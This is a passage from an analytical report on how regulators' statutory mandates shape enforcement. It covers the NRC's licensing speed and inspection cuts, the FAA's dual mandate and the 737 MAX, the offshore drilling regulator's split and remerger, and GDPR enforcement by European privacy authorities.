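Licensing was speeding up before the mission statement changed. In December 2023, the NRC gave the company Kairos Power permission to build its first test reactor in Tennessee, after a wait of about 26 months. In November 2024, it approved construction of two similar reactors next door after only 16 months. The second review was easier because the NRC could reuse much of the first. It also took less time than the 18-month limit in the order, which was issued six months later.

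There have been too few cases since then to show a trend. In five of the eight quarters to March 2026, the NRC completed none of the new-reactor reviews it tracks for Congress. For existing reactors, it introduced a method in October 2025 that sets target hours for each review and concentrates staff time on the riskiest issues. Technology may also be speeding up the work. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, says artificial intelligence is shortening reviews, according to *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026).

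### Fewer inspections

The clearest change in how the NRC polices existing plants is a large cut in routine inspections. According to King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the direct inspection that the NRC planned for a site each year fell by only 7% in a quarter of a century, from 2,165 hours in 2000 to 2,012 hours. In March 2026 the commissioners voted for changes that, together with others from 2025 and plans for security inspections, cut the total by 38%, to about 1,250 hours for a typical site with two reactors.

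The commissioners approved an even larger cut, of 50%, in resources for security inspections, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). By 2028, plant operators will also replace the NRC in leading the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

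The NRC mainly argues that plants have become safer. King reports that the yearly number of events that could have led to core damage has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Emergency shutdowns are about half as common as in the programme's first five years. The average yearly number of serious inspection findings has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before, partly because the NRC changed how it rates security problems.

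This is good evidence that plants have improved, but weaker evidence that they need fewer inspections, because the NRC was inspecting them for about 2,000 hours a year at the time and those inspections may have helped. King accepts that the trends cannot show exactly how many hours are needed. The NRC is keeping at least two inspectors based at every operating plant, which should limit the risk. Commissioner Douglas Weaver also noted that the NRC could adjust the programme again if safety declined significantly.

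It will be harder to detect a decline in safety from inspection reports, because the NRC has also changed what counts as a finding. New numerical thresholds let inspectors drop lower-risk issues earlier, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Weaver expects fewer minor findings in public reports as a result (*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). Companies must still fix the problems inspectors find. But counts of emergency shutdowns and near-accidents will be a better guide to whether plants are getting less safe, since they do not depend on the new thresholds.

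King traces the cuts to section 507 of the ADVANCE Act, in which Congress asked the NRC to identify improvements to its inspections, and to a passage in the order about reducing unnecessary burdens. He does not rely on section 501. Weaver describes the NRC's resources as shifting "from oversight to licensing". The theory of competing tasks would predict this shift when licensing has deadlines and inspection does not, but here the commissioners chose it deliberately and explained it in public.

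### Little change in penalties so far

The 2024 figures for serious enforcement cases come from the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report*, and the 2025 figures come from Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious enforcement actions | 73 | 71 |
| Actions with a proposed fine | 14 | 12 |
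| Total proposed fines | $188,000 | $203,400 |

The NRC took 71 actions in 2025, slightly above the five-year average, so there is no sign that the mission statement made it more lenient in the statement's first year. Only 23 of the actions concerned operating reactors, and most of the others involved users of nuclear materials. The NRC proposed no fines against reactor companies. Total fines were well below the five-year average of $311,400, but large reactor cases in 2021 had raised that average.

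The 2025 figures cannot show the effect of the inspection cuts, which the commissioners approved in 2026. As with the FCA's lighter supervision, any effect on enforcement may appear only later.

### Did a safety-only mandate stop America building reactors?

Many supporters of nuclear power think the 1974 split made the NRC too cautious. They argue that a regulator with no duty to consider benefits will keep asking for more safety, however little each improvement achieves. Like British regulators, the NRC gets more blame for failures than credit for successes, such as when nuclear power replaces coal plants, whose pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity.

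The timing seems to support them, because American utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century. But growth in demand for electricity also slowed at almost the same time. Demand had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it in ten years. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to around 2% or 3%, and at 2.5% demand takes 28 years to double. Utilities then had far more plants on order than they needed, and they cancelled coal plants as well.

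Regulation added to the cost of the reactors that utilities kept building. New safety requirements sometimes forced builders to redo finished work, especially after Three Mile Island, and delays were expensive when interest rates were high. If a utility had spent $2 billion on an unfinished plant and was paying 12% interest, a year's delay cost it $240 million in interest. However, costs and construction times had already begun to rise under the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a duty to promote the industry.

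More recent projects make it easier to separate the effect of licensing from the effect of cost. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large new reactors. Utilities finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, about seven years late and for more than $30 billion. They abandoned another two in South Carolina in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and did not start building the other ten. Natural gas had become cheap, and electricity demand was barely growing. The NRC certified NuScale's small reactor design in January 2023, but the company's first customers cancelled their project that November after the expected price of the electricity rose sharply.

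The NRC had approved the reactors in these cases, so a refusal cannot explain why they were not built. It may still have raised their cost, because each design had to meet its requirements and reviews often took years. Some companies with unusual designs may never have applied. But France has a different regulator, and its new reactor at Flamanville still opened 12 years late at about four times the original budget. The safety-only mandate probably made reactors somewhat more expensive, but weak demand and poorly managed construction seem to have been bigger obstacles. If the mandate was the main obstacle, utilities should now start ordering many more reactors, even where construction costs stay high.

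### Japan after Fukushima

Japan kept regulation and promotion together for much longer. Until 2012 its main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulatory and promotional jobs in the ministry during their careers.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. A commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident "man-made". It found that both the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known about the tsunami risk, and that the regulator had let the industry put off improvements.

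Japan opened a new Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012, outside the economy ministry. Its five commissioners need parliament's approval, and the government restricted staff from moving back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. Ezell and colleagues compared the mission statements of nuclear regulators around the world and noted that Japan's calls for "rigorous and reliable" regulation. They knew of no foreign regulator whose mission statement mentioned efficiency.

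The new authority has behaved very differently from the old agency. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. In 2021 the authority effectively banned TEPCO from restarting its huge Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and it lifted the ban only in December 2023. In 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because an active fault might lie under the reactor at Tsuruga.

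The authority's separation from the economy ministry may not fully explain its behaviour, because it also received stronger powers. It can make existing plants meet new safety standards, which its predecessor had no clear legal power to do. Many of its first staff came from the old agency, so new staff are not the main explanation. The disaster had also turned much of the public against nuclear power, and judges and local politicians delayed some restarts that the authority had approved.

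The separation has since weakened in one respect. After the accident, Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20 years, and put the limit in the law that the new authority enforces. In 2023 parliament moved it to a law run by the economy ministry. The ministry can now let utilities exclude from the limit any years when a reactor was shut down for reasons such as a safety review. The authority still has to inspect ageing reactors and can refuse to let them run. Four of its five commissioners accepted the change, but the geologist Akira Ishiwatari voted against it because no new scientific finding justified it and he did not think it would make reactors safer.

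## Aviation and offshore drilling: agencies told to promote and to police

Congress ended the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate by abolishing the agency. In 1996 it made a smaller change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, oversees airlines and runs air traffic control. Congress edited the sentences that told the FAA to promote aviation but left the agency's structure unchanged. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department broke up the agency that regulated offshore drilling, but the objectives in the law stayed the same. Comparing the two cases helps to separate how an agency's statutory wording and its structure each affect its behaviour.

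### What Congress removed and what it kept

The U.S. Federal Aviation Act of 1958 listed matters that the head of the agency had to "consider" as being in the public interest. These included regulating air commerce so as to "best promote its development and safety" and the "promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics". This duty was much like a British duty to have regard. A separate, stronger section directed the agency's head to encourage and foster the development of civil aviation.

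On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A contractor had packed old oxygen generators without safety caps, and they ignited in the cargo hold. The FAA had earlier turned down a recommendation to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in such holds, judging them not worth the cost. Some of its staff had also suggested in February that ValuJet, a fast-growing budget airline, should have to qualify for its licence again. Critics thought the FAA had let cost-cutting affect safety, and the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to re-examine the dual mandate, according to Lunken, in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*

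Congress did so that October, in a section of U.S. Congress' *104th Congress Public Law 264* headed "Elimination of dual mandate".

| Part of the law | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Priority among the matters to consider | None stated | Safety and security are "the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| How to regulate air commerce | In the way that best promotes "its development and safety" | In the way that best promotes safety |
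| Civil aeronautics | "promoting, encouraging, and developing" it | "encouraging and developing" it, "including new aviation technology" |
| Separate duty | Encourage the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce | Encourage the development of civil aeronautics and the safety of air commerce |

The section changed less than its heading suggested. The FAA no longer had to consider "promoting" aviation but still had to consider "encouraging and developing" it, and it is hard to name anything an official would have to stop doing as a result. The House of Representatives had also wanted to remove the promotional language from the separate duty, but the final text followed the Senate version, which kept it. Congressional negotiators explained that they wanted to address "public perceptions" that promotion might conflict with safety, and did not intend to require "any changes in the FAA's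 current organization or functions".

Ranking safety first was the more substantial change, since the old list had not done so. But the ranking is still part of a list of matters to consider, and the separate duty is still titled "Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce" in Title 49 of the U.S. Code.

### Inspections and fines after ValuJet

The FAA became tougher before Congress changed the wording of its mandate. It inspected ValuJet intensively after the crash, and in June the airline agreed to stop flying and pay $2 million. ValuJet was flying again by the end of September, over a week before the president signed the amendment.

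Inspections did change in the following years. In 1998 the FAA began a new programme at the ten largest airlines, in which inspectors examined how each airline managed risk as well as checking its aircraft and paperwork. The same year it required the smoke detectors and extinguishers it had previously rejected. The crash is enough to explain the cargo rule. The 1996 Act also contained an instruction on inspections that was much more specific than the new objective. The FAA was to give high priority to a computer system for targeting inspections, start using it by the end of 1997 and finish deploying it two years later.

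There is less evidence that the FAA became tougher on penalties. Since 1990 it had encouraged airlines to report their own violations, and those that did usually escaped a fine. Another section of the 1996 Act supported this by letting the agency keep voluntary safety reports confidential. In 2003 the FAA introduced a "customer service" policy that let airlines complain to managers about an inspector's decision.

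The best-known failure under the new wording came in 2007, more than a decade after safety became the "highest priority" in law. Southwest Airlines admitted that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, and an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for several days. A year later, after two of its inspectors had gone to Congress, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine, and it eventually settled for $7.5 million.

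In 2015 the FAA went further and adopted a general policy of preferring corrective action to punishment when a company was willing and able to comply. This is not necessarily deference, because pilots and airlines know about many errors that inspectors would never find, and they report fewer of them if reporting leads to a fine. The approach may have helped American airlines go almost 16 years without a major crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. But it also means that a low number of fines is not evidence of whether the FAA is too close to the industry.

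### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were a harder test of the 1996 amendment. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). On both flights, a faulty sensor caused new software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

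Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the most detailed inquiry, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). In one dispute, FAA specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart.

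Those disputes look like deference. The approval of MCAS is less clear, because it depended on how the FAA divides certification work. Before an airline can use a new model, the FAA must find that the design meets its safety rules. This takes thousands of checks, which the law has let the FAA delegate since 1958. Boeing employees carry out many of them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees, but from 2009 Boeing chose them under a new programme. The House staff called this arrangement "conflicted representation".

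The FAA at first delegated about a third of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and by the end of 2016 it had delegated nearly nine in ten. A few dozen FAA staff were overseeing roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who worked on the agency's behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. An agency that short of staff and money has to rely on the manufacturer, whatever the agency's statutory objectives are.

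A regulator's decision also depends on what the manufacturer discloses. The FAA first reviewed a weaker version of Boeing's MCAS software. Boeing later let the software move the plane's tail surface about four times as far each time it activated, but did not update the safety assessment it had given the FAA. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the House staff found that Boeing had also withheld an internal test in which a pilot judged an MCAS failure "catastrophic". A panel of foreign and American regulators concluded that the FAA's staff had not known enough about the software to assess it independently. A regulator that put safety above everything could have approved the plane on the same information.

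That excuse does not apply to the months after the first crash, which show that the 1996 amendment had not ended the FAA's deference to manufacturers. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It had already told pilots how to respond if the software misfired, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. After the second crash it took three days to ground them, by which time most other major regulators had done so.

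Some blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was effective, and a larger FAA team might also have missed what Boeing failed to disclose.

### Later instructions from Congress

Congress had encouraged the FAA to work faster and delegate more. In 2012 it directed the agency to streamline certification, and a law signed on 5 October 2018 set a goal of making full use of delegation. The 2018 law also required the transportation secretary to "facilitate and vigorously defend approvals" of American aerospace products abroad, a duty that remains in the U.S. Code. The first MAX crash came 24 days after the law was signed. The FAA had approved the plane in March 2017, so the law cannot explain that decision, but it shows how little the "elimination" of 1996 constrained later Congresses. In 2024 Congress added a duty to plan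 how American companies could "efficiently operate and export" new aerospace products.

After the crashes, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act on its behalf, and introduced penalties for pressuring those employees. The FAA had already taken back the final check of each new MAX.

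In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 planes the next day and soon stopped Boeing from increasing production. It was working under the same priority clause as in 2018, so its different response is better explained by two fatal crashes, new powers and intense public attention. The FAA began to return some of the final checks to Boeing in September 2025.

### Promoting rocket launches

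The FAA's space office still has an explicit dual mandate. It licenses commercial rocket launches and must protect the public, but the law also requires it to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" those launches. The office joined the FAA in 1995, and Congress kept its duty to promote launches when it changed the aviation clause a year later. Congress has also barred the office until 2028 from making most rules to protect passengers on private spacecraft. This ban is a stronger restraint than the promotion duty, because the office cannot choose to give the ban less weight.

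The office has still enforced its rules against SpaceX, its most important licence holder. After the first full flight of the company's Starship rocket wrecked its launch pad in April 2023, the FAA grounded Starship for almost seven months and required 63 corrective actions. In September 2024 it proposed $633,009 in fines against SpaceX for using a control room and a fuel depot without approval. After a mishap on a Starship flight on 22 May 2026, it again halted Starship launches until SpaceX had investigated, as Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reports.

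SpaceX leads that investigation under FAA oversight, so the space office relies on the company's engineers much as the aviation side relies on Boeing's. Both offices are short of independent expertise, though their mandates differ. The comparison is imperfect because a rocket usually flies over empty sea, and the space office can protect most people by keeping them away.

The FAA is now trying to make commercial space licensing easier. In July 2026 it proposed to streamline launch, re-entry and spaceport licences (Walsh (2026), *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*). Five more proposals followed in October (SatNews (2026), *DOT Proposes Five FAA Rule Changes to Streamline Part 450 Commercial Launch*). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions to Accelerate Commercial* presents them as a way to "cut red tape".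 In November the FAA proposed to change how companies show that they have protected the public against accidents with multiple casualties, and it is taking comments until 9 December (Jspace News (2026), *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*). A broader overhaul should follow in 2027 (Ryan (2026), *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*).

The promotion duty gives the FAA a legal reason for these changes, but it dates from 1984, so the more likely cause is an executive order of August 2025, which the FAA cites for its November proposals. The department is also hiring more licensing staff, which could shorten the wait without weakening any safety check.

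### The Minerals Management Service

In 1982 the Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service, which leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and policed drilling safety. On 20 April 2010 a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil.

Most people blamed the agency's conflicting tasks as well as the companies. Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, decided within a month to divide the agency. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) took his decision to mean that the government thought separation would have made the accident less likely. The suspected mechanism is that closing a platform delays government revenue, which the agency's superiors notice even though the inspector doesn't receive the money. For example,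 if a platform produces 50,000 barrels a day, oil sells for $80 a barrel and the government takes an eighth, each day that an inspector keeps the platform closed delays $500,000 in royalties.

Plenty of evidence pointed to lax oversight by the Minerals Management Service. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that a consultant had warned six years earlier that the device meant to stop a blowout might fail in deep water, and that the agency required no changes. Employees had accepted gifts, and sometimes sex and drugs, from oil companies. The agency had been considering compulsory safety management systems since 1991, but the industry objected for years and the systems were still voluntary in 2010.

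Gifts to inspectors in Louisiana were more relevant to drilling safety than the worst of the personal scandals. That scandal had little to do with safety because it involved an office near Denver that sold the government's share of oil and gas.

### Carrigan's challenge

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) is the most thorough challenge to the common view. It combines a statistical comparison of federal agencies, a formal model and a history of the Minerals Management Service. Few scholars had tested the effect of competing missions quantitatively, according to a review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

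Carrigan's data come from the Bush administration's scoring of about a thousand federal programmes in the 2000s on their purpose, planning, management and results. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) revisits this comparison. Agencies that combined regulation with other work did score worse on average, which supports the common view. But the government may give combined missions to agencies whose work is unusually difficult or politically contested, and those agencies might do badly after a split too. The White House budget office also based its scores partly on how clear a programme's goals were, so an agency with several goals would lose marks even if it enforced its rules well.

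His second argument is that separating two tasks creates problems of its own when they depend on each other. Carrigan opens the book with the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, whose defenders said that supervising banks gave it information it needed to set interest rates and lend in a crisis. Opponents pointed to the large banks that had failed under its supervision. In offshore drilling, the staff who lease out sites study their geology, which inspectors also need to know to judge whether a well is safe. Whether to split an agency therefore depends on how badly its goals conflict and how much information its staff need to share.

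The history is the most persuasive part of Carrigan's case. The Minerals Management Service ran revenue collection mainly from Lakewood, Colorado, more than 1,000 miles from the Gulf offices that inspected rigs. The two sides had separate managers below the agency's leadership and little to do with each other. Carrigan argues that revenue collection was therefore an unlikely cause of weak inspections, and that the agency favoured drilling because elected politicians and much of the public did, especially when oil prices were high. *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that the agency sped up permits because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to.

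The agency's staffing fits this account better than its mandate does. In 2010 it had about 60 inspectors for nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf, but ten for 23 facilities off the Pacific coast, where voters had opposed drilling since a 1969 spill near Santa Barbara. Each Gulf inspector therefore had more than 60 facilities and each Pacific inspector two or three, even though the agency had the same conflicting tasks in both regions.

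Carrigan's evidence against blaming revenue collection is stronger than the evidence against blaming leasing. The officials who leased the seabed worked in the same branch as the inspectors, so a manager in charge of both groups was well placed to allow more drilling if politicians wanted it.

### What the division changed

Salazar moved revenue collection to a separate office in October 2010. A year later he divided the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which inspected rigs and enforced the rules. Both answered to the same assistant secretary. The presidential commission on the spill had wanted a more independent safety agency, whose head would serve a fixed term.

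The safety bureau hired more inspectors and could concentrate on safety, but the main early reforms came before it existed. In October 2010 the government tightened the rules on well design and made safety management systems compulsory. It had already restricted inspectors from dealing with companies where their friends or relatives worked.

The split improved enforcement less than its supporters had hoped. In 2016 the GAO found that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The maximum fine was also low. In 2010 it was $35,000 a day for each violation, when renting a deepwater rig could cost $500,000 a day. A bureau devoted to safety could fine companies more readily, but only Congress could raise the maximum much.

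Separation also did not prevent a change of political direction. In 2019, under President Trump, the safety bureau relaxed some of the well rules adopted after the spill. The law on offshore drilling, which dates from 1953, calls for "expeditious and orderly development, subject to environmental safeguards". It applied to the Minerals Management Service and then to both of its successors.

Separating the bureaus also created extra work. They shared regional offices, but each needed its own executives, computer systems and support staff, and many projects needed both bureaus. The department was still adjusting how it divided duties between them in 2023, when it moved safety oversight of offshore wind to the enforcement bureau, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*.

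### Recombining the parts

On 3 April 2026 the Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it would merge the two bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, signed the order on 10 July. *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* attributes duplicated management and harder coordination to the split, but does not estimate the cost. It keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest and leaves all existing regulations in force.

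The Interior Department argues that company failures, not the old agency's structure, were the main cause of the Deepwater Horizon spill. NRDC replies, in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, that an independent commission found dangerous conflicts of interest in combining leasing and safety. Both can be true, since companies can cause an accident that a better regulator would have prevented. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators have also warned that the merger could harm safety oversight. Senior Democrats asked for an inquiry (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

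Carrigan's work partly supports the department, because leasing and safety staff do need to share information. But the merger reunites leasing and safety, whose conflict is harder to dismiss, while keeping revenue collection separate, though it probably did the least harm. The order also links the new agency to the administration's goal of "energy dominance", which strongly suggests to managers that leasing should come before safety.

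Other changes will make it hard to measure the merger's effect. The administration plans to cut the agency's staff and budget while greatly expanding leasing and starting offshore mining, according to Energy Central's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. In August the department proposed to ease safety requirements for Arctic drilling (Anchondo 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). That month the agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, said he was leaving for Halliburton (Patteson 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*), the oilfield services company that had cemented the Deepwater Horizon well.

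The order provides a baseline of more than 12,000 inspections a year across nearly 1,300 structures. It requires the agency's director to set clear lines of authority for enforcement by April 2027, and to report by July on what the agency has done to expand and modernise inspections. If inspections per structure fall, the staff cuts may be as much the cause as the merger.

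## European privacy authorities: one main task and a duty to act on complaints

American aviation and offshore drilling regulators had to support the industries they policed, but the authorities that enforce European privacy law have no such duty. They apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and covers the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Authorities in 30 countries work under the same objective clause, so comparing them is a good way to test how far a mandate determines enforcement.

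### Nearly a single mandate

Article 51 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives each authority two aims: to protect people's "fundamental rights and freedoms" when organisations use their personal data, and to "facilitate the free flow of personal data within the Union".

The second aim is to let personal data move freely between EU countries. Authorities serve it mainly by applying the shared rules in the same way, so that a Spanish company can send customer records to its Polish branch without having to follow a second set of privacy rules. They do not have to attract investment or help companies grow. The clause does not rank the two aims, but they seldom conflict, because countries that protect data equally well have little reason to block transfers to each other. In practice, the authorities have something close to a single mandate.

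The GDPR also makes the authorities independent. Their members may not take instructions from anyone, so ministers can do little to steer them as they steer British regulators. Governments still choose the members and set the budgets. In 2014 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that Hungary had broken an earlier privacy law by ending its commissioner's term early.

### When an authority has to act

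Anyone can complain to an authority about the misuse of their data. The authority must investigate "to the extent appropriate", and the complainant can go to court if the authority rejects the complaint or gives them no update for three months.

The Court of Justice has gradually defined what this duty requires. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, complained to the Irish authority that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. In the Schrems II ruling of July 2020, the court struck down the EU–US arrangement that covered many such transfers. It also held that authorities must handle complaints with all due diligence. If an authority finds that data will not be properly protected abroad, and the company does not stop sending it, the authority must suspend or ban the transfer. In May 2023, almost ten years after Schrems first complained, the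 Irish authority ordered Facebook's owner, Meta, to stop the transfers.

The Land Hessen case of 2024 concerned a much smaller breach, in which an employee of a German savings bank looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The regional authority took no action, so the customer sued to make it fine the bank. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Protection of personal data* (2024), the Advocate General, who advises the court, thought that an authority must act whenever it finds a breach but can choose how. The judges were slightly more lenient, and held that an authority need not use its corrective powers where the organisation has already done what was necessary on its own initiative (Court of Justice of the EU, *Personal data protection*, 2024).

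Authorities must still take whatever measures are "appropriate, necessary and proportionate" to remedy a breach, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Case C-768/21* points out. In January 2025 the court also ruled against the Austrian authority, which had refused to handle a complaint from a man who had filed 77 in about 20 months. The court held that an authority cannot call complaints excessive just because there are many.

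A strict duty to handle complaints can leave a regulator less time for other work. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and many people had used AI to write their complaints (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026). By mid-2026 it was on course for more than 20,000 that year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). The most common complaint was that an organisation had not given someone a copy of their data. Most of those complaints began with a different problem, such as a falling-out with an employer or bad customer service.

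In 2025 the DPC concluded 2,569 complaints and four large inquiries. These numbers do not prove that complaints crowd out inquiries, because a large inquiry takes far more work than a complaint. However, the theory of competing tasks would predict that the DPC puts complaints first, since a complainant can sue over a neglected complaint and suing over an inquiry that was never opened is much harder.

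### Same clause, different enforcement

The authorities enforce the GDPR very differently. The Portuguese figures below come from PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), and the French figures are for the CNIL, the national authority.

| | Ireland, 2025 | Portugal, 2025 | France, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases or complaints | 16,160 cases, of which 3,385 became formal complaints | 3,201 cases | 17,772 complaints |
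| Penalties | 4 organisations fined | 2 fines | 87 sanctions, mostly fines |
| Total fines | €530.8 million | €47,000 | €55.2 million |

The authorities do not count cases in the same way, and one large fine can greatly change a year's total. Ireland fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 for letting staff in China access European users' data. Its other fines that year totalled €773,000, all against public bodies. France's total rose steeply in 2025, when the CNIL fined Google €325 million and the fashion retailer Shein €150 million over cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors.

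Even so, the differences are too large to come only from how the totals are counted. Ireland's totals are high because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Portugal's are low partly because companies facing a penalty have to submit physical originals and duplicates of documents, which the authority then scans and returns, and it does not have enough legal specialists for this work. In September 2025 it asked parliament to reform the procedure. Resources explain less of the gap between Ireland and France, since Ireland's DPC had 295 staff and a budget of €29.1 million in 2025, and France's CNIL has about as many staff.

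Irish cases can take many years. In June 2025 the DPC fined Dublin's education and training board over a data breach that the board had reported in November 2018. The DPC also opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in October 2019 and finished its inquiry reports in March 2021, but did not issue a draft decision until December 2025. In September 2026 Google received a fine of more than €400 million over complaints going back to 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). From April 2027, a separate EU regulation will limit cross-border investigations to 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases.

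Collecting the money takes even longer. The DPC has issued €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, but an Irish court has to confirm each fine before the DPC can collect it, and large companies usually appeal. In 2025 it collected €125,000, all of it from the Dublin education board. TikTok has appealed against its fine, and in November 2025 the High Court suspended the DPC's order to stop the transfers to China. By June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering that order after a court ruling (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, 2026).

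The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, says that for years Ireland has effectively not enforced the GDPR against big American technology companies. It also objected when Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, became one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners in 2025. Critics suspect that Ireland's dependence on these companies gives its regulator an informal dual mandate, regardless of the GDPR's text. The size of the Irish fines is some evidence against this, though other countries' authorities had pushed several of them up.

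### How other authorities can overrule Ireland

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across Europe deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main European base. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority does not accept their objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. The board can settle the dispute by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority must follow its decision.

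In 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) concluded that WhatsApp had not told people clearly enough how it used their data, and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Authorities from Germany, France, Italy and several other countries objected, and in July 2021 the European Data Protection Board told the DPC to raise the fine. The DPC then fined WhatsApp €225 million, four and a half times the top of the range it had proposed.

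The WhatsApp case is better evidence on the effect of a mandate than any comparison of annual totals. The authorities considered the same company, facts and law, and had the same objective clause, but they disagreed widely about the right penalty, so the clause cannot have determined it.

The board can also make a lead authority investigate more. In December 2022 it directed the DPC to investigate how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data, such as information about health. The DPC challenged this in court, arguing that the board had exceeded its powers, but in January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the board can order a lead authority to widen its investigation or carry out a new one. So although national authorities are independent of governments, in cross-border cases they must follow the decisions they make collectively through the board.

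### Italy's case against ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no base in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so any national authority could act. Italy's acted first, temporarily banning ChatGPT from processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI blocked access in Italy and restored it about a month later, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training.

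The rest of the case went worse for the authority. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes as the first GDPR fine for generative AI. The authority had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, did not properly explain this to users, and did not notify the authority of the March 2023 breach. It also ordered OpenAI to pay for a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

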